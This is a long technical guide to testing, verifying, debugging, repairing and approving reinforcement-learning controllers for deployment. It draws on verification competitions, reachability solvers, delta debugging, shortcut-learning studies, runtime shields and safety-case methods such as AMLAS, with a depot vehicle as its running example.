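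In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues demonstrated a solver called Reluplex by checking ten properties of these networks. One property is that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never advises that there is no conflict. The checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition still uses 186 combinations of these networks and properties, but now allows only 116 seconds for each.

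*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that eight teams took part that year. Eleven took part in 2026, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,182 in the main part of the competition. The largest network in the benchmarks, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters.

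What a solver can prove about a network depends at least as much on the size of the input region as on the size of the network. One set of benchmarks tests whether an image classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses six classifiers trained specifically to resist small changes in brightness, yet α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions unanswered after spending 1,000 seconds on each.

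For a controller that uses a camera, the more basic difficulty is describing the region of inputs to check, because nobody can write "all images with an obstacle ahead" as a range for every pixel. A benchmark based on an aircraft taxiing system avoids this problem by attaching a second network that generates a camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for other variation in the scene. The solver can then search over those four numbers. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet runway.

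Solvers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Some false proofs may have gone undetected, because the organizers usually discover one only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore include questions whose answers are known in advance.

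Rounding is another problem, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while the controller's computer rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that when an input is very close to the boundary, whether it is a valid counterexample can depend on the details of how the network runs. For a safety-critical property, it would be sensible to use two independent solvers and require a margin, so that rounding cannot reverse the result.

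### From one decision to a closed loop

A proof about one decision does not show that a whole run is safe, since a series of individually reasonable actions can still lead to a collision. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a common way to check the whole run, which is to calculate every state the system could reach:

1. Start with the set of all permitted initial states.
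2. Calculate all the actions that the policy could take from that set.
3. Use equations for the machine's motion to calculate every state that could follow, including the effects of bounded disturbances.
4. Repeat for each time step, and check whether any of the sets contains an unsafe state.

The exact sets of reachable states soon become too complicated, so solvers use larger, simpler sets that are certain to contain them. If these larger sets contain no unsafe states, the system is safe for the number of steps analyzed. If they do contain an unsafe state, the system may still be safe, because the simplification may have added that state.

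The simplified sets can grow very quickly. Suppose the depot vehicle starts up to 1 m from the centre of its lane and steers back by half of its offset at every step. After one step it is at most 0.5 m away. A crude solver treats the offset and the correction as unrelated, so it adds an offset between −1 and 1 m to a correction between −0.5 and 0.5 m and gets a limit of 1.5 m. After ten steps the true limit is 1 mm and the calculated one is 58 m.

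*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this problem with a solver called CLIPPER. The solver combines the policy and the equations of motion for all time steps into one large calculation, which preserves the relation between offset and correction, and then applies branch and bound to that calculation.

CLIPPER was tested on 12 problems with 2 to 12 state variables and 10 to 50 time steps. In four, random sampling suggested that the requirement was false. CLIPPER proved the requirement in six of the other eight, taking between half a second and about 14 minutes. CORA, an established tool, proved it in five of the eight and was faster on three of those. CLIPPER failed on a 12-variable quadrotor and on a spacecraft docking problem with only four variables, so difficulty does not depend on the number of variables alone.

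The proofs hold only for the equations, initial states and number of steps that the examiner supplied. They also treat time as discrete steps, so a vehicle could in principle touch an obstacle between two steps. Reachability analysis therefore best suits a controller with a few numerical inputs and well-understood physics. A camera-guided robot that handles loose objects poses a much harder problem than those in this test.

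### Proving that a feature never changes the action

The definition of causal dependence can itself become a property for a solver. Let z be the suspect feature and x the other inputs. The claim that the action does not depend on z within a region is:

for every x in the region and every permitted z and z′, π(z, x) = π(z′, x).

Here π(z, x) is the action that the policy chooses. The solver receives two copies of the network with the same x but separate values of z, and looks for a case where their actions differ. Until recently, the competition's language could not express a property that applies a network more than once. Version 2.0, released in 2026, permits several networks in one property, so it should be able to express this one.

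Suppose the vehicle has an obstacle reading o and a marker reading m, both between 0 and 1, and brakes when

2o + 0.5m − 1 > 0.

The solver's answer depends on the region:

| Obstacle reading | What the solver finds |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | The vehicle never brakes, so the marker makes no difference |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Counterexample: at o = 0.4, it brakes if m = 1 but not if m = 0 |
| 0.6 to 1 | The vehicle always brakes, so the marker makes no difference |

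A crossed test that used only clear obstacles and empty roads would have revealed no effect from the marker. The solver shows that the marker determines the action when the obstacle reading is weak, as it might be in fog or at a distance.

A proof of independence is stronger than an experiment that finds no effect, because it covers every combination of input values in the region, including those that never occurred in training. A counterexample proves that the network's action can depend on z, but the combination may be impossible on a real road, so the examiner should restrict the region to possible inputs or test the counterexample in the simulator.

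If the policy has memory, the property must also require that z does not affect the memory, since the marker could otherwise affect a later action. In camera images, the marker is not a separate input, so the examiner again needs a generator that can draw the same scene with and without it. If a yellow line can replace the marker, the examiner should vary both together.

A policy whose braking is independent of the marker reading can still be unsafe, because a vehicle that never brakes also satisfies that property. The examiner therefore also has to prove that the vehicle brakes for every obstacle in the region, whatever the marker reading.

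### Requirements that a policy satisfies vacuously

A vehicle that never brakes satisfies the rule "whenever the vehicle brakes, it must sound its horn". Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction, because the rule's condition never occurs. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) shows that trained policies can also vacuously satisfy more realistic requirements.

In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake divided into squares. It must reach the goal, avoid holes and, if it steps on an activation square, later visit a reset square. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves. One crosses the activation square and then the reset square, while the other avoids the activation square. Both meet the requirement and earn the same reward, but only the first shows that the agent can carry out a reset.

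To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether a successful run would still satisfy the requirement if resetting were impossible. If it would, the reset rule did no work in that run. The policy's *vacuity score* is

V = 1 − P(the rule was needed | the run satisfied the requirement).

A score of 1 means that the rule was never needed in a successful run.

In the frozen lake task, the training reward influenced the vacuity score. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the whole requirement scored 0.237 higher, on average, than other agents with the same success and reward. Agents also rewarded for progress scored 0.165 lower than comparable ones. In a taxi task, every trained policy avoided the situation that would have required a maintenance visit, so the results don't show whether any of them would make one.

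Bacchiani proves that retraining a policy without a rule and comparing the results can mislead an engineer about whether the rule shaped the original policy. If some policy always satisfies the full requirement, it also earns the maximum reward under the weaker requirement that omits the rule, so both training runs could produce it. Any difference between the resulting policies may then be due to chance. In a review of 173 published requirements, only 631 of their 4,526 parts passed a basic check for whether such a comparison could be valid.

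The environments in this study were small enough for every score to be calculated exactly, and the agents used tables of values instead of neural networks. It is therefore unknown how often deep policies satisfy their requirements vacuously, but an examiner can estimate the score from ordinary rollouts by counting how often each rule came into play.

That count can change the meaning of a clean test considerably. Suppose the depot vehicle must stop within two seconds whenever a person steps out, and it satisfies this rule in all 10,000 rollouts. If someone stepped out in only 12 of them, the evidence about stopping comes from 12 rollouts, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate when a person steps out is

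1 − 0.05^(1/12) = 22%.

A policy that avoids people altogether may be driving well, but its stopping behaviour goes untested. Bacchiani recommends adding scenarios that force the condition to occur. The rule "always brake for an unmarked obstacle" most needs such scenarios, because every policy satisfies it in every run of the depot simulator.

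## Tracing a failure to its cause, repairing it and testing again

When a test produces a failure, an engineer's first job is to make it short and repeatable. This means saving everything the run depended on, including the network's weights, the random seeds, the starting state and the contents of the policy's memory. The engineer then replays the run about 20 times and records how often it fails.

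### Reducing a failure

A long run contains many details that had nothing to do with the failure. *Delta debugging*, a method that Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced for ordinary software, removes them by trial. Suppose the depot vehicle skidded in a run with eight unusual conditions: a wet floor, a slope, a tight turn, low light, a heavy load, sensor noise, a litter bin and a pedestrian. The method works like this:

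1. Split the conditions into two halves and run each half alone. If one still produces the skid, discard the other half and repeat.
2. If neither does, split the conditions into smaller groups. Run each group alone, then run everything except that group. Keep any smaller set that still produces the skid.
3. Stop when removing any single condition prevents the skid.

In this example, the wet floor, the slope and the tight turn remain. This set is *1-minimal*, meaning that removing any one of them alone prevents the skid. A different, even smaller set might also cause a skid.

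This procedure assumes that one run is enough to show whether a set of conditions causes the failure. If the vehicle skids in only 20% of replays, there is an 11% chance that ten runs in a row will be clean even when the engineer has removed nothing important. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* therefore repeats each candidate test and checks that it reproduces the same kind of failure with similar measurements. Faster versions of the method repeat runs only when necessary and look for stable moments from which to start the shortened test. Saving time matters for the paper's elevator system, where one test can cover a whole day and thousands of passengers.

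The reduced tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, probably because the discarded parts had added randomness. An engineer should still measure the final failure rate on fresh runs, because a search that keeps whichever candidate failed most often tends to overestimate that rate.

### Grouping failures

Reduction also makes failures easier to group. Two collisions can follow nearly the same path even though the vehicle never braked in one and braked but skidded in the other. Failures are better grouped by the conditions left after reduction, the first wrong action and the resulting harm.

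The engineer can check whether a group of failures shares a cause by finding a change that prevents one of them and applying it to the rest. If restoring the roadside marker prevents 18 of 20 collisions, the other two probably have a different cause.

### Experiments that separate the causes

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator defect | Repeat the reduced case in another simulator or, slowly, on the real machine | The failure disappears, and measurements show that the first simulator was wrong |
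| Sensor fault | Give the policy the true values at the same moment | The policy acts correctly |
| Actuator fault | Send the same commands to a healthy machine | The healthy machine responds correctly |
| Wrong reward | Compute the training reward for the failed run and for a safe run from the same start | The failed run earns as much or more |
| Shortcut | Cross the suspected cue with the feature that should determine the action | The action follows the cue |
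| Lack of skill | Leave all the cues as they were in training, but make the task harder | The policy fails where another controller succeeds |

The simulator comes first because a defect there would make the other results unreliable. Sensors and actuators come next because a policy retrained on a machine with a weak brake could learn to compensate for the brake.

A failure can have two causes, so the engineer should also correct them one at a time and then together. If the vehicle has a worn brake and its policy brakes late at unmarked obstacles, replacing the brake may prevent the collision in the test even though the policy still depends on the marker.

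### Checking whether the machine carried out the command

Natan, Stern and Kalech (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Systems*, define the problem of finding actions that failed in execution. They start with a consistency score between 0 and 1, which measures how likely the recorded states are if the policy chose the actions and a simulator of the healthy machine produced the results. A diagnosis is needed when the score is at or below a chosen threshold.

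In a *weak fault model*, the engineer knows only how the machine should behave, so a diagnosis can identify which actions went wrong but not how. A *strong fault model* also describes the possible faults, such as a steering motor that turns left when commanded to turn right. The weak model is enough for replacing a part quickly, while the strong one can help an engineer compensate for the fault.

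If the policy and machine are deterministic and the record is complete, a single mismatch identifies a faulty action. Randomness makes diagnosis harder. Suppose a healthy brake fails to slow the vehicle on 5% of attempts on a wet floor, and a brake with an intermittent fault fails on 50%. If attempts are independent, each failure multiplies the odds that the brake is faulty by ten, and each success roughly halves them. Missing records make diagnosis harder still, because the engineer also has to infer what happened between the recorded states.

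Natan and colleagues provide recorded runs from seven simulated tasks, including Taxi and Pong, in which a fault replaces the policy's chosen action with another, but they do not test a diagnosis method on these runs. Their consistency score also cannot detect a shortcut. A vehicle that ignores an unmarked obstacle is doing what its policy commands, so its record is perfectly consistent. A low score could mean that the simulator is wrong, so the table suggests trying the same commands on a healthy machine.

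### Finding the moments that caused a failure

A policy may succeed in one simulator but fail in another, or on the real machine, and the two environments can differ at hundreds of time steps. In *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (2026), Li, Lee and colleagues look for the steps that matter. They replay the failed run using the original simulator's response at selected steps and measure how much of the lost return is recovered. They then use Shapley values to divide the loss among the steps.

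Testing every combination of steps would be impossible, so the method first treats each half of the run as a single unit. It discards any part with a negligible share of the loss, splits the rest again and continues until it reaches single steps. A run of 1,750 steps needs 11 rounds.

In one test, a Pong agent scored 21 in the ordinary game and 15 in a version that sometimes blanked the screen. Only two of the blackouts, at steps 536 and 1,311, caused the drop in score. The first had no visible effect until about step 600, so an engineer who looked only at the moment the agent lost the point would have missed the blackout. In CoinRun with occasional gusts of wind, correcting two of about ten shortened jumps restored the full return in a 1,000-step run.

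The method needed 28 to 156 rollouts in Pong. A version without the repeated splitting averaged 750 rollouts for the shortest run and rarely or never succeeded within 5,000 rollouts for runs of 500 steps or more. Li and colleagues blamed the smallest number of top-ranked Pong steps whose correction restored the score, so their 100% success rate in Pong partly results from that choice. A simpler maze test is more convincing, because the team planted up to five penalties and the method found all of them, even in runs of a million steps.

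All these experiments compared one simulator with an altered copy. The method has to restart the simulation from saved states, which is impossible on a real machine. It also assumes that only a few steps matter and that they all change the return in the same direction. If one gust lowers the return by a point and another in the same part of the run raises it by a point, the two effects can cancel out and the method may discard both gusts.

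Knowing that step 536 mattered gives the examiner a good starting state for intervening on individual features, but it does not explain what the policy relied on at that moment.

### Finding which changes to the actions would help

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, look for patterns across many runs. Their method, *nonlinear targeted causal reduction*, adds a small random shift to each action before the machine carries it out. It then learns a much simpler model of how these shifts affect the return:

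- The *target* Y is the return, or the part of it that the engineer wants to explain.
- The *high-level cause* Z = τ(states, actions) is one number that summarizes the run.
- A second function, ω, converts the list of action shifts into a single shift in Z.
- In the simple model, Y = αZ + a constant + random noise.

Training adjusts τ, ω and α to satisfy a consistency condition. For any list of shifts i,

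distribution of (Z, Y) in real runs with shifts i ≈ distribution of (Z, Y) in the simple model after Z moves by ω(i).

Suppose a task has two steps, its return is a₁ + 3a₂ plus noise, and the first action doesn't affect the second. Then Z = a₁ + 3a₂ and ω(δ₁, δ₂) = δ₁ + 3δ₂ satisfy the condition. Raising the first action by 0.3 changes the return by the same amount as raising the second by 0.1, as the simple model predicts. A summary that weighted both actions equally would predict a larger effect from the first change, which the runs would not show.

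Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a class of systems in which noise and shifts are added to the variables, an exact summary is unique apart from its scale and a constant. The proof requires shifts of every size. They conjecture that if the range of shifts is limited, infinitely many summaries could satisfy their main training criterion, so they add a penalty that keeps the distribution of Z close to a bell curve. For the control tasks, they also make τ a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each time. This lets an engineer read the result as heat maps, but it leaves out interactions, such as a speed that is dangerous only in a certain position.

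In one task, the controller has to swing a pendulum upright with limited torque. The researchers shifted the torque during the first 75 of 200 steps and explained the reward over the rest. Their conference slides, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (2026), show that Policy A earned an average reward of −28.01 when the pendulum started at the bottom right and swung clockwise, but −30.38 when it started at the bottom left and swung counterclockwise. The task is symmetrical and the starting angles were random, so the difference comes from the policy. An earlier linear version of the method did not detect this difference.

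For policy B, ω indicated that more negative torque would help, especially towards the end of the shifted period. The policy often let the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then swung it through a full turn to recover. A direct test of this explanation would add negative torque near the top in new runs and check whether the pendulum stays up.

**Robot table tennis.** The second task used a simulated arm with four joints and air-powered muscles. Swinging the arm back before the ball arrived and forward as it arrived was associated with high total reward, and swinging forward too early with low total reward. The robot also had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced near the net. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this. But the researchers shifted the muscle commands, not the ball, so the findings about the ball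 come from natural variation between shots.

The method requires a lot of computation. Each analysis used ten million episodes, 100 for each of 100,000 sets of shifts. Collecting them took about 150 processor-core hours per pendulum policy and 3,400 for table tennis. The method also shows only which actions affect the return, not which observation led the policy to choose them. For the depot vehicle, it might show that earlier braking prevents collisions, but the engineer would still need a crossed test to learn that the policy did not brake until it detected the marker.

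### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature from the input | The task never needs it | Other inputs carry the same information |
| Break the correlation in training | The policy must still see the feature, or engineers cannot remove it cleanly | The new data creates another correlation |
| Add failure cases to training | The policy lacks a skill or rarely met the condition | The policy memorizes the cases |
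| Change the reward | The failed behaviour earned a high reward | The new reward has its own loophole |
| Restrict the controller's use | Operators or sensors can recognize the dangerous conditions | The machine enters those conditions unnoticed |

Removing the feature is the most direct repair for a shortcut, and it worked for the readable Pong agents. But removing the clock from the heating controller may not be enough if the outdoor temperature also reveals the time. Breaking the correlation works better for camera images, and the CoinRun team did this by varying the coin's position. For the depot vehicle, this means training with unmarked obstacles and with markers on empty roads. Training with only unmarked obstacles could produce a policy that brakes for obstacles but still stops for every marker.

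Failure cases are most useful when they cover a range of conditions. For the skid, engineers could vary the slope, friction and radius of the turn instead of replaying one corner. A new reward can change the policy's behaviour everywhere, so it needs the widest retest.

Restricting the vehicle's use can be the quickest repair. For example, a depot could close its wet slopes to the vehicle until engineers have retrained its controller. This would not work for unmarked obstacles, because applying the restriction would require a separate, reliable obstacle detector.

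### Diversity in robot training data

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on breaking correlations. It studies policies that learn many tasks by imitating demonstrations, so its results are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The main dataset, Open X-Embodiment, combines more than a million episodes from separately collected sub-datasets. Of the 182,158 tasks in one table, only 165 appeared in more than one sub-dataset.

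This separation gives a policy an easy way to guess the task. When the team told three policies to put a spoon on a towel, the policies consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different sub-dataset.

To measure the problem, let u be the task, v the camera viewpoint, I their mutual information and H the entropy, a measure of variety in bits. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks or viewpoints, Xing and colleagues show that

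2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C = 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, C = 8 and it falls to ⅓.

This fall makes variety look more effective than it is. In both cases, I is 1 bit because the viewpoint always identifies which sub-dataset an example came from. More variety within separate sub-datasets only makes that bit a smaller share of the total, and removing the bit requires overlap between them.

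In simulation, the researchers trained three kinds of policy on two sub-datasets with different viewpoints and object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. More variety within the sub-datasets, or less difference between them, generally reduced the use of shortcuts. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and gave each task its own viewpoints, one policy's success on the swapped pairings fell to zero because the extra viewpoints had created new correlations.

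They also tested a real robot arm with the policy π0. Each of two objects appeared from only one viewpoint in the original data. The team tried adding a third object filmed from both viewpoints and, separately, using generated images to show the original scenes from the other viewpoint:

| Training data | Shortcut score, as judged by people | Success on swapped pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 20% |
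| With the third object | 0 | 75% |
| With generated viewpoints | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object did not remove the original correlation, since the first two objects still appeared from one viewpoint each. If all three were equally common, the viewpoint would still provide ⅔ of a bit of information about the task. The policy probably improved because it now needed the instruction for some examples and then used it for the others as well. The extra demonstrations may also have improved success simply by adding data.

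For the depot vehicle, a few kinds of scene in which the marker and the obstacle appear separately might similarly be enough, even if the two appear together in most scenes. But a reinforcement-learning policy may stop reaching those scenes as its behavior becomes routine, which happened with the maze agent, so engineers should check that the scenes still occur late in training.

### Why the repaired policy needs new interventions

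Replaying the old failures is necessary, and the number of replays needed depends on how often the original policy failed. If it failed in 20% of replays, the repaired policy must pass 14 in a row before the chance of an unrepaired policy doing the same drops below 5%. If the original policy fails the reduced test in 80% of replays, two passes are enough. The repaired policy may still fail at a lower rate than the original.

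The repaired controller may also have learned to rely on another cue. For example, if engineers remove markers from half of the training scenes but a yellow line still precedes every obstacle, the vehicle could brake for 97% of unmarked obstacles and still miss most obstacles that have no line before them. Repeating the original crossed test would not reveal this, because that test never removed the line.

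A policy can also memorize the failures it was retrained on. One of the humanoid agents and some of the repaired Go programs coped with the old failures but not with new ones. Engineers should therefore keep some groups of failures out of training and use them for testing. If the vehicle trains on skids from one ramp, skids from a different ramp are a better test than the same ramp with a new random seed.

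Finally, the repair may worsen ordinary performance. A vehicle that stops constantly will pass every collision test, so the retest also has to measure unnecessary stops and lost time.

### Retest checklist

1. Fix the new weights and record the software, the training data and the repair.
2. Replay every reduced failure, using its original failure rate to choose the number of runs.
3. Vary the conditions around each failure, and include groups of failures that were not in the training data.
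4. Repeat the crossed test for the original cue. Then test the cues correlated with it, both separately and together.
5. Run the old and new policies with the same seeds in ordinary conditions, and compare their returns, safety margins and unnecessary stops.
6. Run a new failure search on the new policy, plus a differential search for failures that the old policy avoided.
7. Use the reserved test conditions, then replace any that influence another round of repairs.
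8. If the repair restricts the controller's use, test whether the system recognizes the limit in time and stops safely.
9. Repeat any formal proofs, and start the count of clean rollouts again from zero.

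## Judging whether the evidence is enough to deploy

After the retest, someone has to decide whether to deploy the controller, often by reading a report on tests they did not run. A statement in the report such as "the policy uses the marker" could rest on a correlation or on an experiment, so the reviewer should first find out which.

### Which evidence supports which claim

The table lists evidence from weakest to strongest. The *operating distribution* in the last row means the conditions the controller will meet in use and the probability of each.

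| Evidence about the marker | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Markers and braking occur together in the logs | The policy could have learned to brake for markers |
| An attribution highlights the marker | The marker is worth testing |
| Changing the marker changes the action | The policy's braking depends on the marker in the tested scenes |
| Changing the marker changes the outcome | That dependence affects collisions or lost time in the tested scenes |
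| Tests across the operating distribution measure the change in outcome | The dependence will cause roughly this many collisions per thousand trips |

More data of the same kind, such as a million extra logged trips, does not support a stronger claim. The Pong and Amidar experiments showed changes in the outcome, but games have no real-world operating conditions that could be used to weight those changes.

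The claim that a policy does *not* depend on a feature needs more support than the claim that it does. A finding of no effect should come with a narrow confidence interval, a check that the edit changed the feature, and a test that also removed the correlated cues.

This ranking applies only to claims about dependence. The reviewer also needs a statistical limit on the failure rate.

### Statements that should lead to rejection

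A reviewer should send a report back if its conclusion relies on any of these statements:

- **"The heat map is on the obstacle, so the policy does not use the marker."** Attributions can suggest an experiment but cannot replace one.
- **"Removing the marker made no difference."** This is inadequate without the number of runs, the confidence interval and the result of removing the yellow line as well.
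- **"The failure search found nothing, so failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000."** That calculation requires random rollouts from the operating distribution.
- **"The controller passed 30,000 tests."** The reviewer needs to know how often each hazard occurred in them, and whether anyone excluded failed runs.
- **"The network is formally verified."** The report must state the property, the input region and, for a whole run, the equations of motion.
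- **"The new version passes every test that the old one failed."** It may have memorized those cases or switched to another cue.
- **"The failure was a simulator artefact."** Someone should have measured the real machine and shown that the simulator was wrong.
- **"The safety shield prevents all unsafe actions."** This depends on how far ahead the shield looks, how accurate its model is and what it does when no safe action remains.

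The reviewer should also check that the weights on the machine are the ones that the engineers tested.

### A worked decision

Suppose engineers have retrained the depot vehicle and report three findings:

1. **A mild shortcut.** In the crossed test, the vehicle braked for every marked obstacle but missed 20 of 1,000 unmarked ones. The 95% upper limit on that miss rate is 2.9%.
2. **A rare unexplained failure.** In one arrangement of pallets near a doorway, the vehicle drove into the stack in 6 of 20 replays. The engineers could not find the cause. Depot records suggest that this arrangement occurs once in 20,000 trips, which would mean about one collision in 67,000 trips.
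3. **A clean statistical test.** The vehicle completed 30,000 random rollouts, each with one marked obstacle, without a collision. The 95% upper limit is 1 in 10,000.

The second and third findings are compatible, because a failure that occurs once in 67,000 trips has a 64% chance of not appearing in 30,000 rollouts.

The depot will accept one minor collision in 5,000 trips, provided that only goods are at risk. Whether the findings are good enough depends on where the vehicle will work:

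| Proposed use | What follows from the findings | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced hall at walking pace, with 1 obstacle in 1,000 unmarked | At most 1 collision in about 7,800 trips | Deploy |
| Same hall during stocktaking, with 1 obstacle in 5 unmarked | Up to 1 collision in 170 trips | Restrict: park the vehicle during stocktaking |
| Aisles shared with staff | People have no markers, and the tests included no people | Retrain with people and unmarked obstacles, then test again |
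| Hospital corridors, with no suitable simulator or records | None of the test results apply | Refuse |

The first limit combines the clean test with the crossed test:

0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.029 = 0.000129.

As in the earlier calculation of this kind, confidence in the combined limit is at least 90%.

The clean test also puts an upper limit on how often the unexplained failure would happen in the fenced hall, but only if the simulator produces the doorway scene as often as it occurs there. Because the cause is unknown, nobody can predict whether moving the pallets would make the failure more common. The depot can accept this uncertainty when the worst outcome is a damaged pallet. When staff are in the aisles, an unexplained failure to stop is a good reason to keep the vehicle out, even if the failure seems very rare.

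The depot should decide before deployment when it would withdraw the vehicle. It could agree to do so after a fourth collision in the first 10,000 trips, because the chance of four or more collisions in those trips would be about 4% if the true collision rate were at the calculated limit.

The same 2% miss rate is tolerable in the first row but unacceptable in the third. How serious a shortcut is depends on how often the cue and the hazard occur separately in service, and on who could be harmed when they do.

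### What monitors and shields can compensate for

A *runtime monitor* checks the controller while it works, and raises an alarm or switches to a backup if it detects a problem. A *safety shield* checks each action before the machine carries it out and replaces unsafe ones. Both can protect against a failure even if nobody knows its cause, as long as they can still detect the danger.

For example, a shield with its own laser scanner could stop the depot vehicle before an unmarked obstacle. If the scanner misses 1 obstacle in 100, and its misses are unrelated to the policy's, the two together will miss 1 unmarked obstacle in 5,000. If dust causes both to fail at once, the benefit is much smaller. A shield that gets its obstacle positions from the policy's own network may provide no protection.

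Safeguards must also act early enough to prevent a failure. Suppose the vehicle travels at 2 m/s, makes a decision every 0.1 seconds and can brake at 2 m/s². It needs 1 m to stop but moves only 0.2 m in one step. A shield that simulates only the next step will let the vehicle keep driving until the obstacle is 0.2 m away, when it is too late to avoid a collision. The shield should instead simulate one more step at full speed followed by full braking, which takes 11 steps in total. Monitors can also be too late. Ahmed and colleagues tested alarms for robot policies and found that they typically came after the failure had begun.

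*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) shows both the benefits and the limits of a shield on simulated power grids. Malik trained policies with PPO to keep every power line below its thermal limit. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and, if any line's load would be too high, made the controller do nothing instead.

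In the stress test, Malik forced power lines out of service on a small grid. The table gives averages over 20 episodes of at most 200 steps, and a load of 1 is the limit:

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions the shield blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | 50 | 1.21 | None (no shield) |
| Ordinary policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

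The hierarchical policy chooses from a short list of abstract actions, which a separate layer checks and carries out.

The shield tripled the ordinary policy's survival time. But the average peak load was still 14% over the limit, which is hard to reconcile with Malik's description of safety as a hard constraint that holds whatever the policy does. The shield probably fell short because doing nothing can be unsafe when a line has just failed, and because a one-step simulation cannot detect an overload that builds up slowly. Malik acknowledges the second problem and suggests looking several steps ahead.

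The hierarchical controller did much better, but its shield blocked only one action every four episodes. Most of its advantage therefore probably came from the policy and its restricted choice of actions. The stress test did not include a hierarchical policy without a shield, so it cannot show how much the shield contributed.

On a much larger grid that the policies had not seen in training, even the ordinary policy survived all 200 steps, with a peak load of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the full system. This test was too easy to show that the shield was necessary. The preprint still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, so it would be wise to wait for an independent replication before relying on the exact numbers.

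Frequent interventions are also evidence about the policy. If the depot vehicle's shield often stops it for unmarked obstacles, the policy still relies on the shortcut, and any obstacle the scanner misses could cause a collision. The operator should record these interventions and count them as failures of the policy, even when no harm results.

### What the AMLAS method asks for

Engineers in safety-critical industries often present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, and training, verifying and deploying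 the model.

The requirements must cover both the component's performance and its robustness to variation in its inputs. The verification data must be independent of development and should contain difficult but realistic cases. After deployment, monitors check whether the component still meets its requirements, and the wider system needs a way to recover if it does not.

AMLAS does not require evidence of causal dependence, but such evidence fits naturally within it. In the worked example, a stop-sign detector must remain accurate across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, and the data must include every viable combination of these conditions. If the developers of the depot vehicle listed "marker present" and "obstacle present" as conditions, the same rule would require them to produce scenes in which each appears without the other. If nobody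 suspects the marker, the completed safety case could still miss the shortcut.

Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning and say that reinforcement learning needs an adapted version. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) propose one, AMLAS-RL, in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. AMLAS-RL replaces the fixed datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers do not see it while building the controller. Imrie and colleagues also recommend scenarios that could expose *reward hacking*, where a policy exploits a wrong reward, but they do not ask for interventions on suspected cues.

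Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle with three requirements:

| Requirement | 500 random trials | 250 trials starting close to the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of trips | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones | 15.51 on average | 23.48 on average |
| Collide in at most 10% of trips | 5.4% | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues treat the random trials as a pass and the targeted ones as a failure, and advise returning to an earlier stage. That is the right decision, but a strict reviewer would also have questioned the pass. The 60.8% success rate over 500 trials has a 95% confidence interval of about 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. Many individual trips could also have exceeded 20 steps in unsafe zones, even though the average was 15.51.

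The formal part of the example contains another error that a reviewer should catch. The definitions use 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the properties to check swap them, so as printed they require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of trips. The reported results make sense, so this is probably a misprint, but a solver would check the wrong property without reporting an error.

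### Aviation guidance and the EU AI Act

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its guidance on machine learning in successive issues of a concept paper. Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. The agency took comments on the proposal until 12 August 2026.

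The concept paper is not binding. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post summarizing the opening chapters of the proposed issue, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system. Developers must define the conditions the system is meant for, show that the training data or scenarios represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the system works in new situations. More critical systems need stricter checks.

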